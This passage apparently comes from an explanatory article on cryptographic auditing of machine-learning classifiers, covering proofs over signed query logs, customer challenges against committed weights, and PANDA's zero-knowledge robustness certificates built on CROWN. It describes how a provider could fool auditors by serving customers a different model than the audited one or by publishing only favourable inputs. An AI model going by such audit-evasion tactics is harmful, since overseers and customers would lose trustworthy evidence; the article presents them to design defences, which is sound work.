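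A boundary search is not robust in this sense, because one false label among 1,091 can change its result. That puts ε below 0.1%, so the checker would need at least as many queries as the searcher. Goldwasser and Kalai also show that robustness isn't enough for a proof that anyone can check with few queries, short public parameters and no random choices. Their counterexample takes a majority vote of the oracle's answers.

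Their results are theorems about how resource use grows, not measurements. For a log of 1,091 queries, replaying signed entries is simpler and already takes few resources. A single proof would be more useful for a study with 50 million queries, whose signatures alone would take 3.2 GB. A zero-knowledge proof could also let a searcher keep personal records private. Goldwasser and Kalai report that independent work by Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız achieves zero knowledge for programs that use signed answers.

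### Whether users get the committed model

A provider could answer every audit query with the model behind C and serve its customers a different one. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In their scenario, a company tunes a model for safety and loses some performance. It publishes the tuned model's safety results, then serves the untuned version.

The searcher's log can't rule this out, because it covers only the searcher's queries. Customers need the same kind of evidence for their own labels. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge a label after receiving it. The provider then has to prove that the weights behind C give the same label for that input. The provider should also sign each label it returns, so that it can't later deny having returned it.

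A successful proof shows that the committed model gives the same label the customer received. As South and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that this model produced the label, since another model may give the same label for that input. If the deployed model's label differs from the committed model's on 2% of customers' inputs, 149 random challenges have a 95% chance of exposing at least one mismatch. For the network with 19,800 parameters, all 149 proofs take under eight minutes in total.

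A searcher can also send the winning bracket from an ordinary customer account and compare the labels, since ordinary inputs rarely reveal a shifted boundary.

To cover the cost of challenges, South and colleagues suggest paying a customer who exposes a false label the cost of a proof divided by the probability of a random audit. But the break-even reward depends on how often audits fail. If one label in 50 is false, that reward is 50 times the cost of a proof, no matter how rarely customers ask for one.

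### Proving that nothing flips within a radius

A search log gives only an upper bound on the boundary distance, even with a proof for every label. A provider can also use the weights to prove a lower bound. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving that no input within a given L-infinity distance of x₀ has a different label. The checker sees C, x₀, the distance and the architecture, but not the weights.

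PANDA builds on CROWN, a verifier that bounds each ReLU unit's output between two straight lines. For example, if a unit's input can range from −1 to 3, its output lies on or below the line that rises from 0 to 3 over that range. CROWN carries these bounds through the network to get an upper bound on each other label's score minus the starting label's score. If all these upper bounds are negative for inputs within the distance, the label can't change there.

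As with other incomplete verifiers, the limits can be too loose. Take a network with one input number x, starting at 0, whose only rival label has a lead of

−0.3 + 0.5x − max(0, x).

This lead is never positive, so the label never changes. If CROWN replaces max(0, x) with a lower line of either 0 or x, the upper bound on the lead at a distance e is −0.3 + 0.5e, so CROWN can prove that nothing flips only up to a distance of 0.6. PANDA can also handle lines with slopes between 0 and 1, and a slope of ½ would remove the problem in this example. In larger networks, the bound usually stays somewhat loose, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a flipped input exists.

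The provider runs CROWN outside the proof and then proves that CROWN's results satisfy the necessary equations. For ReLU, the equations require the upper line to meet the function at both ends of the range and the lower line to have an allowed slope. The provider therefore doesn't have to prove how it chose the lines.

Zhong and colleagues tested a network with 2.9 million parameters that reads handwritten digits. On one core of an AMD EPYC 9575F processor, the proof took an average of 226 seconds to make and 9.6 seconds to check. Running CROWN without the proof took 0.44 seconds, so the provider can try ten distances in under five seconds and prove only the largest one that works. FairProof, an earlier system for such proofs, handled networks with only about 100 parameters.

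These times are for versions of the protocols without the zero-knowledge property. Zhong and colleagues expect that adding it would increase the times by a small constant factor. The proofs also cover only the rounded calculation, not the original model. Rounding never changed whether a claim passed in the tests, but Zhong and colleagues don't prove that it can't. They say a concurrent system, Azkaban, accounts for rounding but has slower and larger proofs. PANDA's basic statement rules out only one other label at a time, so a checker should also confirm that the claim covers all of them.

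PANDA's lower bound and the searcher's upper bound give a range for the boundary distance if both refer to the same x₀ and the same C. For example, if PANDA proves that no input within 0.02 of x₀ flips and the search finds a flipped input at 0.05, both under L-infinity, the boundary distance is between 0.02 and 0.05. The lower bound of 0.02 also holds under L2, because L2 distance is never smaller than L-infinity distance, but it may be weak there.

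Only someone with the weights can make such a proof, so an outside searcher depends on the provider's cooperation. The provider could also publish only the inputs for which CROWN gives good results. The auditor should therefore choose the inputs and have the provider report every failed attempt. If an attempt fails, the lower bound for that input stays at zero, but the searcher's upper bound still holds.
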